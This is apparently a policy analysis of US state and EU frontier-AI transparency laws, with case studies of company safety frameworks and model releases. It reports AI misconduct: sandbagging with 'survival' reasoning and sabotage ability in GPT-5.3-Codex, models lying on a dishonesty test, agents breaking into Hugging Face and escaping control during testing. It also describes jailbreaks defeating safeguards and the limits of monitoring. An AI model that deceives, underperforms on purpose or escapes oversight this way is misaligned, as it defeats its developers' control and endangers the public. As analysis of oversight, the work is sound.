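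That extra detail could help readers indirectly. If a framework allows models above a threshold to be released only with a tested filter, and a transparency report says that a model is above the threshold, readers can infer that the conclusion depends on the filter. But New York requires this detail only in the framework, which describes the company's general procedure, and not in the transparency report on a particular model. Neither state expressly requires that report to disclose which side of a threshold the model is on.

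The state laws also differ from the Code when a safeguard fails. They require a developer to publish a new transparency report when it deploys a new frontier model or a substantially modified version of one. Replacing or removing a separate filter arguably modifies the product but not the model. If the capable model's filter stopped working, its developer would have to update its Model Report in Europe, but might not have to publish a new transparency report in either state.

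### Redactions

California and New York let developers redact published documents where necessary to protect trade secrets, the developer's cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with other laws. Developers must describe and justify each redaction as far as the reason for secrecy allows, and keep the unredacted information for five years. The redaction clauses don't give state agencies a right to see the unredacted information.

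A redacted summary can reveal more than a vague one. Suppose the developer of the capable model includes its filter's success rate in the summary and then redacts it. It would normally have to add a note such as "performance of an output filter, withheld to protect public safety". Readers would learn from the note that a filter exists and that its performance was relevant enough to include. A developer that never put the figure in its summary has nothing to redact and does not have to explain the omission.

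*Preparing for Compliance With the NY Raise Act*, an article on a legal news site, reports that a lawyer named Agarwal expects more redactions in frameworks than in transparency reports, because the latter are aimed more at the public. Heavy redaction of a framework could remove much of the extra detail that New York requires.

### Could "low risk" be misleading?

California and New York ban materially misleading statements about catastrophic risk. The ban also covers statements about how a developer manages that risk and, for a large developer, whether it follows its framework. It is harder to judge whether a statement is misleading when it is accurate about the product but omits the reason for the risk conclusion.

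Suppose the developer of the capable model publishes only the sentence "We found the catastrophic risk to be low." The developer can reasonably defend that sentence. The risk that matters under both laws arises from what the developer does with the model, including how the model is deployed, and this developer deploys it with a filter. Readers of system cards also know that commercial models usually have safeguards.

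The case against the sentence is that many readers would judge the model differently if they knew about the 800. A customer planning to use the model without the developer's filter would want to know, and so would an official considering how well the company should protect the weights. Both laws also define catastrophic risk to include risk from a developer's "storage" of a model. If the weights were easy to steal, a working filter wouldn't make the overall risk low, and the sentence could be false as well as incomplete.

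Small changes in wording matter. "The model cannot help with biological weapons" would be false. "The model gives useful help on 0.4% of dangerous requests" is misleading, because the figure describes the model together with its filter. "With our safeguards in place, the risk is low" would be much easier to defend, and its first five words state what the conclusion depends on.

The good-faith exception protects a statement only if it was reasonable as well as honest. If the developer had tested the refusals and the filter against attacks, and had good security, its bare statement that risk is low would probably be protected. The defense would be much weaker if staff had reported a working jailbreak a week before publication. The California committee listed the exception among the changes that narrowed SB 53 in response to opponents.

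The ban could also encourage companies to write less. In comments on *What SB 53, California's new AI law, does*, an online forum post explaining the statute, one reader argued that it gives companies a reason to avoid discussing catastrophic risk at all. Another doubted that anyone could easily prove bad faith or unreasonableness in court. Someone pointed out in reply that large developers must publish their frameworks and risk summaries, so they cannot stay silent altogether. But the required summaries can still say very little. A developer that explains how its filter works makes more statements that someone could later call misleading than one that writes only "low risk".

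In New York, the penalties for misleading statements appear to apply only to large frontier developers, although the ban itself covers smaller ones too.

### New York's replaced text

The RAISE Act that Governor Hochul signed in December 2025 was considerably stricter. She signed it with an approval memo, listed as number 76 on the legislation tracker BillTrack50. According to Davis Wright Tremaine, she wrote that the bill would impose broad obligations "without adequate specificity".

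The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025) dealt with "critical harm", meaning at least 100 deaths or serious injuries, or at least $1 billion in damage, from a weapon of mass destruction or from certain criminal conduct by an AI model acting without meaningful human intervention. It required large developers to have a "safety and security protocol".

| Subject | Text signed in December 2025 | Text as amended in March 2026 |
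|---|---|---|
| Testing | The protocol describes the testing procedure in detail | The framework describes in detail how the developer assesses capability thresholds |
| Test records | Detailed enough for third parties to repeat the tests; kept while the model is deployed and for five more years | No equivalent duty |
| Safeguards | The developer must implement appropriate safeguards against unreasonable risk | The framework describes how the developer applies mitigations |
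| Release | Forbidden if it would create an unreasonable risk of critical harm | No equivalent limit |
| Public results for each model | Not required | Summaries in the transparency report |
| Access for officials | The protocol on request, with only the redactions that federal law requires | No equivalent right, though the state's AI office may consider requiring developers to send it their frameworks |
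| Misleading documents | No knowingly false or materially misleading statements or omissions | No materially false or misleading statements, with a good-faith exception |

The old testing procedure had to examine whether the model could evade control, and whether people could misuse or modify it, run it with more computing power, or combine it with other software in ways that raised the risk. For the capable model, a serious test of modification would include retraining it to stop refusing, which would reveal the 800. Under the earlier version of the act, the Attorney General could also have sought an injunction, while the amended act mentions only civil penalties.

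Even so, the old text would not have made the developer say why the risk wasn't unreasonable. A release would have been lawful whether the reason was weak abilities, good behavior or strong filters. The records would have helped an investigator work out the reason afterward, but the public would have seen the protocol without any results. The amendment improved this by giving the public a summary for each model.

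The change to the rule on misleading documents also makes a report harder to challenge in one way and easier in another. The earlier text covered "omissions", which would have made it easier to challenge a report that left out the filter. But it also required the state to prove that the developer acted "knowingly", and the amended act doesn't contain that word.

DIGIT can make rules, including publication requirements that promote safety and transparency. This power would seem to cover a rule requiring transparency reports to give results both with and without safeguards. Davis Wright Tremaine notes that the California agency responsible for SB 53 has no comparably broad authority, so a similar requirement in California would probably need a new law.

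According to Spangler, Hochul said in September 2026 that the state could also require measures such as an AI "kill switch". A DIGIT rule requiring such measures would face the same doubt as a rule setting a minimum performance for filters.

The table below compares what each text requires a developer to put in writing when it considers a model's risk acceptable. The California and New York rows cover large frontier developers.

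| Text | Reasons for the conclusion | Risk without safeguards | Conditions under which the conclusion fails | Who can read it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act | Not expressly required; evaluation results and descriptions of measures | Only if the provider's evaluations cover it | Not expressly required | AI Office and national authorities, on request |
| Code of Practice | Detailed justification, with safety margins | Yes, compared with the risk with mitigations in place | Yes, if reasonably foreseeable | AI Office; the public gets a summary only where necessary |
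| SB 53 | Not expressly required; summaries of assessments, results and other steps | Not expressly required | Not required | The public, subject to redactions |
| RAISE Act, as amended | The same as SB 53, unless DIGIT adds requirements | Not expressly required, unless DIGIT adds it | Not required, unless DIGIT adds it | The public, subject to redactions |

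## Company frameworks as binding promises, and the GPT-5.3-Codex dispute

California and New York let each large frontier developer choose its own thresholds and safeguards, then require it to follow what it has published. In February 2026, about six weeks after SB 53 took effect, the Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of breaking its own framework with the coding model GPT-5.3-Codex. OpenAI responded with a claim about the model's capability, saying that its framework didn't require the safeguards in question because the model had not shown that it could work independently for long periods.

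### How a framework binds the company that wrote it

Suppose the developer in the thousand-request example promises to put a filter on any model that gives more than 500 useful answers without safeguards. Its capable model gives 800. If the developer releases that model without a filter, California can seek a penalty of up to $1 million, even if the release harms nobody. A competitor that set its threshold at 900 would not break its promise by releasing an identical model without a filter.

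SB 53's good-faith exception covers statements, such as those about risk or compliance, but not a failure to follow the framework. A developer that sincerely misreads its own framework could therefore still be liable, although a court would first have to decide what the framework meant.

SB 53 also lets a developer change its framework, as long as it publishes the new version, with a justification, within 30 days of a material change. The developer with the 800 useful answers could raise its threshold from 500 to 900 before release and explain that competitors had done the same.

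Some companies also have more than one framework, and it matters which of them the law covers. Gallagher gives Anthropic as an example in *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*, which presents the Midas Project's findings. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy contained detailed voluntary commitments. Just before SB 53 took effect, the company published a separate and much thinner Frontier Compliance Framework to satisfy the new law. In February 2026, Anthropic dropped its voluntary commitment to pause development if it could not meet its safety thresholds. According to Gallagher, the legally binding document never included that commitment.

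OpenAI also has two documents, the older Preparedness Framework and the *Frontier Governance Framework*, which follows the laws more closely. For example, the governance document's definition of loss of control combines the Code's wording about directing, modifying or shutting down a model with SB 53's list of crimes. If OpenAI relies on the governance document to comply with SB 53, breaking the Preparedness Framework would violate the law only where the governance document incorporates it. A false statement about the Preparedness Framework could still be illegal, because SB 53's ban on false statements covers how a developer manages catastrophic risk.

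Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law*, wrote in Fortune that California law now made the safety commitments in OpenAI's Preparedness Framework binding. In July, Nolan (2026), in *AI safety experts say OpenAI’s rogue models may mean the company has ...*, called the framework voluntary. In its February replies to Fortune, OpenAI disputed what the framework meant but did not argue that it lacked legal force.

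### What the thresholds measure

In most of the leading developers' frameworks, reaching a threshold triggers particular safeguards. The frameworks differ in what a model has to do to reach one.

| Company and framework | What a threshold measures | Type of evidence |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, Preparedness Framework (2025) | Whether the model has a described ability, such as automating cyberattacks | Capability |
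| Google DeepMind, Frontier Safety Framework | Whether the model has reached a "Critical Capability Level" | Capability |
| Anthropic, Responsible Scaling Policy before version 3.0 | Whether the model has an ability that calls for stronger safeguards | Capability |
| Meta, Frontier AI Framework (2025) | Whether the model would make a catastrophic scenario possible that people could not otherwise carry out | Capability, judged by the harm it would add |
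| xAI, Risk Management Framework (2025) | How often the model answers restricted questions, and how often it lies | Behavior and safeguards |

Capability thresholds are hard to satisfy with filters alone, which is their main advantage. But they also give a company an incentive to conclude that its model is weak. Holden Karnofsky, who helped design Anthropic's policy, wrote that it created "an enormous amount of pressure to declare our systems lack relevant capabilities", as Gallagher reports. Crossing a threshold could have forced Anthropic to slow down while its competitors continued. Karnofsky did not think that Anthropic had made unreasonable decisions under this pressure.

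These thresholds also depend on the company testing the right model. Google's framework promises new evaluations when an update brings "meaningful new capabilities or a material increase in performance". On February 12, 2026, Google released an updated Deep Think mode for Gemini 3 that scored 84.6% on ARC-AGI-2, a test of abstract reasoning, compared with 31.1% for Gemini 3 Pro. Google told the Midas Project that the existing evaluations applied because Deep Think ran on Gemini 3 Pro. It later said it had also run further safety tests. A week after the update, Google released Gemini 3.1 Pro. Gallagher infers that Deep Think had already been running on this newer model, which would mean that the evaluations Google pointed to were of the older one.

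Meta's 2025 threshold compares the model with what people could do without it. If a rival's open-weight model already gave 800 useful answers, Meta could argue that the 800 from its own model made no new scenario possible. This comparison is a reasonable way to estimate added harm, but the result depends on other companies' releases. If every developer reasoned this way, each could cite the others' models as a reason not to count its own.

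### xAI's answer and dishonesty rates

xAI's August 2025 framework set two numerical limits that work very differently from capability thresholds. For biological and chemical weapons, the model had to answer fewer than 1 in 20 restricted questions. For loss of control, it had to lie less than half the time on MASK, a test that gives a model a reason to lie and checks whether its statement contradicts what it says without that pressure.

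In the thousand-request example, both products give useful answers to 0.4% of dangerous requests, so both would pass a 5% limit. If the capable model's filter failed but its refusals still worked, it would give useful answers to 80 of the 1,000 requests, or 8%, and exceed the limit. The weak model would still pass. The limit therefore helps check whether safeguards are working, but it does not show that the capable model could give 800 useful answers without them.

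The dishonesty limit applies to a tendency, and it is lenient, since a model that lied in 49% of test cases would pass. One week after publishing the framework, xAI released Grok Code Fast 1, which lied in 71.9% of cases. According to Gallagher, xAI justified this by saying that the limit did not apply to a model designed for coding. Gallagher replies that the risk of losing control of a model is arguably greater when it acts as an agent, as coding models do. A later model, Grok 4.1 Thinking, lied in 49% of cases, just under the limit.

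California could not have penalized the release of Grok Code Fast 1 under SB 53 because the law was not yet in force. Gallagher, writing after March 20, 2026, still judges xAI by the 50% limit and mentions no replacement.

Neither limit would be enough by itself under the Code, whose safety and security chapter xAI has signed. For weapons and loss of control, signatories must define risk tiers in terms of model capabilities. xAI could keep the answer rate as a test of its safeguards and add the dishonesty rate to a tier as a measure of propensity. For example, a tier might cover models that can disable a monitoring program in half of attempts and that lie on more than 20% of MASK questions. xAI would still have to measure how often a model can disable the program, even if its dishonesty rate were low.

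### How GPT-5.3-Codex came to be treated as High

OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex on February 5, 2026. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* has two danger levels, "High" and the more severe "Critical". The model's system card defines High cyber capability as removing existing bottlenecks to large-scale cyber operations. A model could do this by automating whole attacks against reasonably well-defended targets, or by automating the discovery and exploitation of vulnerabilities that matter in real operations.

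To turn this definition into tests, OpenAI studied past cyberattacks that caused severe harm. It found that every attack had required three skills, and it matched a test to each skill. Professional capture-the-flag exercises measure the ability to find and exploit weaknesses by having the model break into a system and retrieve hidden text. CVE-Bench measures consistency. Cyber Range measures whether a model can carry out an entire attack on a simulated network.

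| Test | GPT-5.2-Codex | GPT-5.3-Codex |
|---|---|---|
| Capture-the-flag, professional level | About the same as its successor | About the same as its predecessor |
| CVE-Bench | 87% | 90% |
| Cyber Range | 8 of 15 scenarios | 12 of 15 scenarios |

The clearest improvement was on Cyber Range, where a model passes a scenario if it succeeds at least once in 16 attempts. In one scenario, GPT-5.3-Codex noticed that a server was running a modified program, found a copy, worked out how the program functioned and used a flaw in it to take over the server. Earlier models had managed this only when testers gave them the memory addresses they needed. GPT-5.3-Codex still failed three scenarios, including one that required it to avoid an intrusion detection system.

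The change on CVE-Bench was much smaller, from 87% to 90%. OpenAI ran the test's 34 challenges three times each, so the difference is about three successes in 102 attempts, which could easily be chance. OpenAI wrote that GPT-5.2-Codex had lacked the consistency required for High, and CVE-Bench is the test it associates with consistency. If that test decided the matter, the two models may have been almost equally consistent, although only one met the requirement.

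All three tests also leave out important parts of a real attack. The capture-the-flag exercises have attack paths fixed in advance, CVE-Bench covers only web applications, and the simulated networks are less actively defended and less cluttered than real ones. Irregular, an outside security company, found that GPT-5.3-Codex solved none of the challenges in Irregular's own test of long, multi-stage attacks. OpenAI therefore wrote that it had no definitive evidence of High capability but could not rule it out. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, left out this uncertainty in a post on X, calling the model "our first model that hits 'high' for cybersecurity" (Fortune, 2026).

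### The safeguards attached to the rating

According to Nolan's July article, a High cyber rating under the framework triggers four kinds of protection: tighter security, safeguards against misuse before public release, safeguards against misalignment when the company uses the model internally on a large scale, and help for defenders at other organizations. The misalignment safeguards should catch a model that deceives its developer, hides its abilities or otherwise works against the developer's intentions.

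OpenAI described its misuse safeguards in detail. It trained the model to refuse harmful requests, monitored conversations, suspended abusive accounts and required identity checks for people who often used the riskiest functions. In about ten hours, testers at the UK's AI Security Institute wrote a single message that got harmful answers past the safeguards for 77.8% of a set of prohibited requests, with up to 200 tries at each. OpenAI nevertheless relied on its mitigations to judge the remaining misuse risk low enough, partly because it expected to detect users who succeeded and fix the weaknesses they found.

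The section on misalignment is much weaker. OpenAI reported that it had been monitoring its internal use of Codex models for five months, but only "asynchronously", meaning that it could not stop an action before it took effect. It acknowledged that this monitoring would not be adequate for a formal report on safeguards against internal deployment risks, but thought it gave some evidence of a low tendency toward misalignment.

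Because OpenAI conceded that its monitoring fell short, the dispute was mainly about whether the framework required anything more.

### What the framework's wording required

The Midas Project read the framework literally. It argued that a High rating in cybersecurity triggers safeguards against misalignment, whatever the model's other abilities, and that OpenAI was treating the model as High but did not appear to have put those safeguards in place. The system card's introduction seemed to support this reading, because it said OpenAI was treating the model as High and "activating the associated safeguards".

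OpenAI replied in a note in the same system card that it had "recently realized" the wording was ambiguous and could suggest that a High cyber rating always required these safeguards. It said it had meant that they were necessary only when High cyber capability occurred "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, the ability to operate independently over extended periods. A spokesperson told Nolan that GPT-5.3-Codex had not demonstrated this ability in proxy evaluations, and that internal experts, including the company's Safety Advisory Group, had confirmed the result.

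A good argument supports OpenAI's intended rule. To copy itself out of the company or sabotage research, a model would need hacking skills, the endurance to finish the job and a tendency to try. Suppose an escape takes 100 consecutive steps, and the model has a 90% chance of completing each one and cannot recover from mistakes. Its chance of escaping is 0.9^100, or about 0.003%. With 20 steps, the chance would be about 12%. Lack of endurance can make a skilled model much less dangerous, so a developer might sensibly reserve its most expensive safeguards for models with both hacking skills and endurance.

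But that argument is about what the framework should have said. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, read the relevant documents and did not find them ambiguous. Gallagher reports that two other commentators, Zvi Mowshowitz and Steven Adler, reached the same conclusion. The timing also weakens OpenAI's case, because the company explained its intended meaning only in the document that accompanied the release. If the explanation amounted to a material change, SB 53 required OpenAI to publish a modified framework with a justification, and promising to clarify the point in future versions would not be enough.

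### Could OpenAI show that the model lacked autonomy?

Even if OpenAI read the framework correctly, its defense also had a technical problem. OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework* listed long-range autonomy among its "Research Categories", areas for which the company was still developing threat models and advanced tests. OpenAI admitted in the system card that it had no robust evaluations or thresholds for long-range autonomy. It relied instead on substitutes such as TerminalBench, a set of tasks that a model performs through a computer's command line.

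The safeguard therefore takes effect at a level of long-range autonomy that nobody has defined. Under the Code, a risk tier based on long-range autonomy would have to be measurable, so OpenAI would first have to specify what counts as long-range autonomy.

The rest of the evidence in the system card was mixed:

| Evidence that the model could work independently for long periods | Evidence that it could not |
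|---|---|
| OpenAI saw signs of "improved long-horizon autonomy" in the simulated attacks | The model failed three of the 15 attack scenarios |
| The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a government testing body, saw it make progress after tens of hours of analysis | Irregular's testers found that it often gave up or asked for hints, against instructions |
| It coordinated an attack over unreliable connections, which no earlier model had done reliably | It solved none of Irregular's long, multi-stage challenges |

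A developer could reasonably have concluded from this that GPT-5.3-Codex was not very autonomous. Ruling out high autonomy would have been harder, and that was the standard OpenAI had just applied to cyber capability. The evidence on both abilities was inconclusive, but OpenAI assumed that the model had hacking skill and lacked autonomy. OpenAI had largely finished the safeguards it needed under the first assumption, but not the ones it would have needed if it had assumed the model was autonomous.

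There was also some reason to doubt the test results. Apollo Research, an organization that tests models for deception, found that GPT-5.3-Codex sometimes sandbagged on questions in subjects such as biology and chemistry. In some cases, the model's written reasoning mentioned "optimizing for survival" by avoiding restrictions on its deployment. Apollo did not report sandbagging on the autonomy proxies.

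Apollo also reported an average score of 0.88 out of 1 on tests that told the model to sabotage another AI model, up from 0.66 for GPT-5.2-Codex. The model's rate of covert action was low but not zero. Apollo noted that this increase in ability could weaken safety arguments that depend mainly on a model being unable to cause harm. OpenAI's argument against additional safeguards relied partly on the model's limited abilities, though it concerned endurance rather than sabotage skill.

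The Midas Project's case has weaknesses too. It argued that OpenAI could not definitively prove that GPT-5.3-Codex lacked long-range autonomy, because an earlier, less advanced OpenAI model already led benchmarks of autonomous work. But no test can prove that an ability is absent, so this standard would be too strict for any capability claim. The group's literal reading also makes autonomy irrelevant, so the argument matters only if that reading fails. The group would then have to show that GPT-5.3-Codex met a condition for which no threshold exists.

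Outsiders also could not see exactly how OpenAI used the model. The safeguards apply to large-scale internal use, which may begin well before a public release, so February 5 is not necessarily the date of any breach. An investigator would want to know how many employees and automated systems were using GPT-5.3-Codex, since when, and what the monitoring could stop. SB 53 does not require companies to publish any of this.

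### After the break-in at Hugging Face

Five months later, OpenAI's argument about autonomy was much harder to make. In July 2026, GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable unreleased system broke into Hugging Face in an attack that lasted about two and a half days. Tyler Johnston, founder of the Midas Project, told Nolan that these models clearly had long-range autonomy and asked where the safeguards were.

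The attack does not show that GPT-5.3-Codex had the same ability in February, because the models involved were newer. It matters more for GPT-5.6, which OpenAI was already treating as High in cybersecurity. GPT-5.6 seems to have met both conditions in OpenAI's own reading of the framework. OpenAI might still argue that the framework's safeguards apply to large-scale internal deployment, whereas the attack happened during testing.

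Such a distinction would leave a serious gap, because a framework that requires isolation and monitoring only for deployment could omit them during capability tests. These tests often run without refusals and other safeguards, so the developer depends on those two protections to contain a model that may be at its most dangerous.

The break-in also raised the question of whether OpenAI's models had passed the Critical threshold. Under the framework, a model has Critical cyber capability if it can either independently find and exploit unknown flaws across many well-defended systems, or devise and carry out a new kind of attack on a well-defended target when given only a general goal. Johnston thought a plain reading covered the July attack, but he acknowledged room for dispute. The first criterion refers to flaws "of all severity levels", and it was unclear whether the models had found the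 most severe kind.

On August 18, OpenAI announced in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) that an upcoming model, Astra, might meet the Critical threshold. OpenAI had paused reinforcement learning, training that rewards successful behavior, for two weeks on its latest models intended for deployment. Its largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold. Some work on Astra continued in environments that met new security requirements.

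In its framework, OpenAI promises to "halt further development" of a Critical model until it has specified safeguards and security standards for that level. It is unclear whether a partial pause satisfies this promise. OpenAI had concluded only that Astra "may" be Critical, and it could argue that its new requirements were the standards the framework called for. In February, however, OpenAI treated a model as High because it could not rule out that the model had reached that level. To be consistent, it would have to treat Astra as Critical on similar evidence.

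In August, OpenAI also announced changes to its monitoring. Before the break-in, it mainly monitored the uses it considered riskiest and did not cover every training run or test in which a model could use tools. It now requires monitoring of all reinforcement learning and evaluations with tools for models at least as capable as Sol. The system is supposed to raise an alert within 30 minutes of detecting concerning activity. For the most serious alerts, staff should stop the activity unless they establish within another 30 minutes that the alert was false.

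None of these requirements depends on a separate finding of long-range autonomy. OpenAI also promised to "evolve" the Preparedness Framework to cover monitoring, alignment and security throughout training and deployment. That revision could remove the disputed condition or state it clearly enough to prevent arguments about its meaning.

OpenAI had also opposed SB 53 at first, but in August it asked California to strengthen the law (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*).

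### What California has done

When the Midas Project made its accusation in February, the Attorney General's office would neither confirm nor deny an investigation. Hirst and Hossain write in *California Continues to Lead on AI with New Legislation and Enforcement Steps* that Attorney General Rob Bonta planned to hire an AI expert and "investigative technologists".

The first investigation the California Attorney General's office made public concerned the Hugging Face attack. It began in September, according to Duball's *OpenAI faces California DOJ subpoena amid growing cybersecurity incident notices*, and the office subpoenaed OpenAI at the end of the month. The office said in *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026) that it was also monitoring the wider industry's compliance with California law.

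In mid-November, California Attorney General Bonta sued OpenAI. His office's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI used a flawed environment, without proper oversight, to test models it knew to be dangerous, misled the public about its safeguards, and failed "to comply with its own internal policies". It also alleges that OpenAI admitted to losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. No court has ruled on these allegations.

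The alleged conduct closely resembles two things SB 53 prohibits, making misleading statements and breaking one's own framework. But the complaint's caption cites California's unfair competition and public nuisance laws, not SB 53. These older laws let the state ask a court to order changes in how OpenAI tests its models, whereas SB 53 provides for civil penalties. The complaint's introduction covers the July attack and similar incidents, but not the February dispute.

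The unfair competition law covers unlawful business practices as well as misleading ones, so a case under it can rest partly on a violation of another statute. The court might therefore have to interpret a company's safety framework. Or it could decide the case on OpenAI's public assurances alone, without settling whether a High cyber rating required safeguards against misalignment.

Evidence may be hard to obtain in either case. According to the state, OpenAI answered its subpoenas mainly with public information, blog posts and a few dozen redacted messages. CyberScoop's *California sues OpenAI over AI agents’ summer hacking spree* (2026) reports that the state accuses the company of repeatedly obstructing its investigations. The argument about GPT-5.3-Codex started from the public framework and system card, but an investigator would need internal records to establish what safeguards OpenAI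 actually had.

Only the Attorney General can sue for penalties under SB 53. In November, four organizations instead sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and two SpaceX companies under the unfair competition law. Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) argues that the companies have no reliable method of controlling their systems. This directly challenges the adequacy of their safeguards, whereas a claim that a company broke its own framework would have to be based on what the company had chosen to promise.

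## What published reports rest on: weapons and cyberattacks

OpenAI and Anthropic now concede that their best models could help with a serious cyberattack, and they justify releasing them by pointing to safeguards. They now make much the same argument about known biological and chemical weapons. They still claim that their models are too weak to help, but mainly with novel weapons, meaning ones that nobody has made before.

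### From "below the threshold" to reliance on safeguards

OpenAI's November 2025 system card for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, a coding model, still made a capability claim about cyberattacks. It described the model as very capable in cybersecurity but below the company's High threshold. OpenAI expected later models to cross that threshold soon, and within three months it could no longer rule out that GPT-5.3-Codex had crossed it.

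In April 2026, Anthropic wrote in the system card for Claude Mythos Preview that it had decided not to offer the model to the general public because of the model's "large increase in capabilities". It instead gave a limited set of partners access for defensive security work. In June, the company released a successor, Claude Fable 5, to the general public with added safeguards. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for that release describes breaking the cyber safeguards as "extremely difficult (though not impossible)".

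OpenAI repeated the same steps at Critical, its highest danger level. In August it announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* that it "cannot rule out" Critical capabilities in its model Astra. On September 3 it confirmed the Critical rating and released the model.

| Date | Model | Conclusion about cyberattacks | What the decision rested on |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 2025 | GPT-5.1-Codex-Max | Below High | Capability |
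| February 2026 | GPT-5.3-Codex | High not ruled out; released | Mitigations |
| April 2026 | Claude Mythos Preview | Too capable for general release | Mitigation (restricted access) |
| June 2026 | Claude Fable 5 | Released to the public with safeguards | Mitigations |
| September 2026 | GPT-6 Astra | Critical; released to the public with safeguards | Mitigations |

When a developer writes "we cannot rule it out", it is describing its evidence, and the model may still turn out to be harmless. But the developer can no longer argue that the model is safe to release because it lacks a dangerous capability. Once OpenAI had written this about Astra, further test results were unlikely to reassure anyone, and OpenAI had to base the case for release on something else.

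Anthropic also changed how it reaches its conclusions. Version 3.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, adopted in February 2026, puts less weight on ruling a capability in or out and more on an overall assessment of risk, according to *Section 2*, an outside summary of part of the Mythos Preview card. This approach suits cases where test results are inconclusive. For example, *Behold Mythos!*, an article on the education site DeepLearning.AI, reports that Anthropic found it "difficult to say" whether people with undergraduate-level knowledge could use Mythos 5 to make biological or chemical weapons. But outsiders can check an overall judgment less easily than a score and a threshold.

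### GPT-6 Astra and cyberattacks

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) says in its capability assessment that OpenAI believes Astra meets the Critical threshold. Its safeguards section reports that OpenAI's leadership determined that "these safeguards are sufficient for Astra's public launch". Only the leadership's determination is a reason to accept the risk, and it is a mitigation claim.

The evidence for the rating is strong. In one test, OpenAI's experts gave Astra the source code of a widely used browser and asked it to find and exploit unknown flaws. They supervised for safety but were not allowed to offer ideas. After 29 hours Astra had a working attack, but the version of the browser it attacked turned out to lack some of the usual protections. It adapted the attack to the official release in another 12 hours. In a separate test, Astra started with an ordinary user's access to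 a hardened operating system and took control of the system within 12 hours.

Some of the benchmark scores are less convincing. Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, which asks a model to turn 41 known flaws in V8, a JavaScript engine, into working attacks. OpenAI thinks this score may be inflated because some of the flaws were in Astra's training data. In one task, Astra failed to exploit the assigned flaw and instead used a different one recalled from training. OpenAI therefore built a second version from flaws disclosed after Astra's training data ended. Astra did far better than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, on that version too, and discovered two new flaws.

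The security company Irregular independently tested Astra, which solved 86 of the 226 challenges in Irregular's set of attacks on real software and hardware. GPT-5.6 Sol solved 34. But Irregular saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target, and OpenAI's definition of Critical requires attacks on hardened systems. The rating therefore relies on OpenAI's own browser and operating-system tests. Any error in the rating would be on the cautious side, because the higher rating brings stronger safeguards.

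OpenAI's safeguards start with training Astra to refuse prohibited requests. A fast classifier flags conversations about cybersecurity or biology and passes them to a second model, which rates how dangerous an answer is and can block it. For higher-risk uses, another program monitors Astra's internal activity for patterns that tend to precede harmful content. OpenAI can also restrict or ban accounts.

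OpenAI tested the refusals alone on a fixed set of prompts written to trick models into helping. Astra refused 91.5% of the cyber prompts and GPT-5.6 Sol refused 59%. The comparison favors Astra somewhat, because the prompts were designed to defeat earlier models. Even 91.5% would not be enough without other protection. If every prompt had an independent 8.5% chance of success, an attacker who tried ten would have a 59% chance of getting at least one harmful answer:

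1 − 0.915^10 ≈ 0.59

The better evidence comes from testing the model and its safeguards together. OpenAI tried previously reported cyber jailbreaks on the model with its safeguards in place. None led to a qualifying attack on ExploitBench, where the model without safeguards had scored 100%. Four private companies then searched for new jailbreaks. Unlike ordinary attackers, they could see which layer of safeguards had blocked each attempt. None found a jailbreak that drew out prohibited help while leaving the model capable enough to use it.

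However, OpenAI's own searches found new jailbreaks that produced help with developing attacks, and the company added protections against them before release. This record supports a claim that Astra's safeguards are hard to break, but doesn't show that nobody will break them. OpenAI expects any model of this type to have some jailbreaks that work across many requests.

In the card, OpenAI found that the second-stage monitor performed about as well as the one it used with an earlier model, GPT-5.5. That result is less reassuring when the newer model is more dangerous. In the thousand-request example, 4 useful answers get past the filter however capable the model is, but they can do much more damage if the model can take over an up-to-date browser.

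### The same model for approved defenders

OpenAI also offers Astra under looser restrictions to approved security professionals through its Daybreak Blue program. The system card gives completion rates for both configurations. OpenAI had earlier announced that advanced cybersecurity work would at first be open only to a group of testers.

| Request | Astra with standard safeguards | Astra with Daybreak Blue |
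|---|---|---|
| Write a proof-of-concept attack on a known weakness | 2.4% | 92% |
| Simulate an attacker in an authorized exercise | 7.4% | 76.9% |

The underlying model is the same, so the gap between 2.4% and 92% comes entirely from safeguards. For an approved user, OpenAI's case depends on the identity check, the extra account security it requires, and continued monitoring. Some limits also remain, since Astra with Daybreak Blue fully completed only 3.5% of requests on a broader test of advanced cyber requests.

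The restriction also has a downside for the public. The standard product refuses nearly all requests for a proof-of-concept attack, though most people who make them are probably checking whether their own systems are vulnerable.

### GPT-6 Astra and biological weapons

OpenAI reached two conclusions about Astra's biology risk, each on a different basis. It treats Astra as High, meaning that the model might give a novice meaningful help in making a known biological or chemical threat. It does not treat Astra as Critical, which would mean helping an expert develop a highly dangerous new threat or completing the whole engineering process without people.

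The High rating comes from four tests of laboratory knowledge. OpenAI compared Astra with human experts. It also calculated a second score that counts refusals as correct answers, as it did for earlier models.

| Test | Threshold, based on experts' scores | Astra's score | Score with refusals counted as correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Virology troubleshooting with images | 31% | 55.78% | 63.11% |
| Fixing errors in published protocols | 54% | 41.36% | 45.37% |
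| Tacit knowledge, multiple choice | 80% | 63.33% | 90.00% |
| Fixing errors in unpublished protocols | 36.4% | 48.44% | 63.46% |

Astra passes three of the four thresholds, but it passes the tacit-knowledge threshold only after adjusting for refusals. It answered 38 of that test's 60 questions correctly, got 6 wrong and declined 16. Excluding the refusals gives 38 of 44, or 86%, so Astra exceeds the 80% threshold under either method of correcting for refusals.

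OpenAI calls the High rating precautionary. It is considering retiring two of the three tests that Astra passed, because models now score so high that the tests may no longer distinguish between them. Studies of people working in real laboratories could still change the rating.

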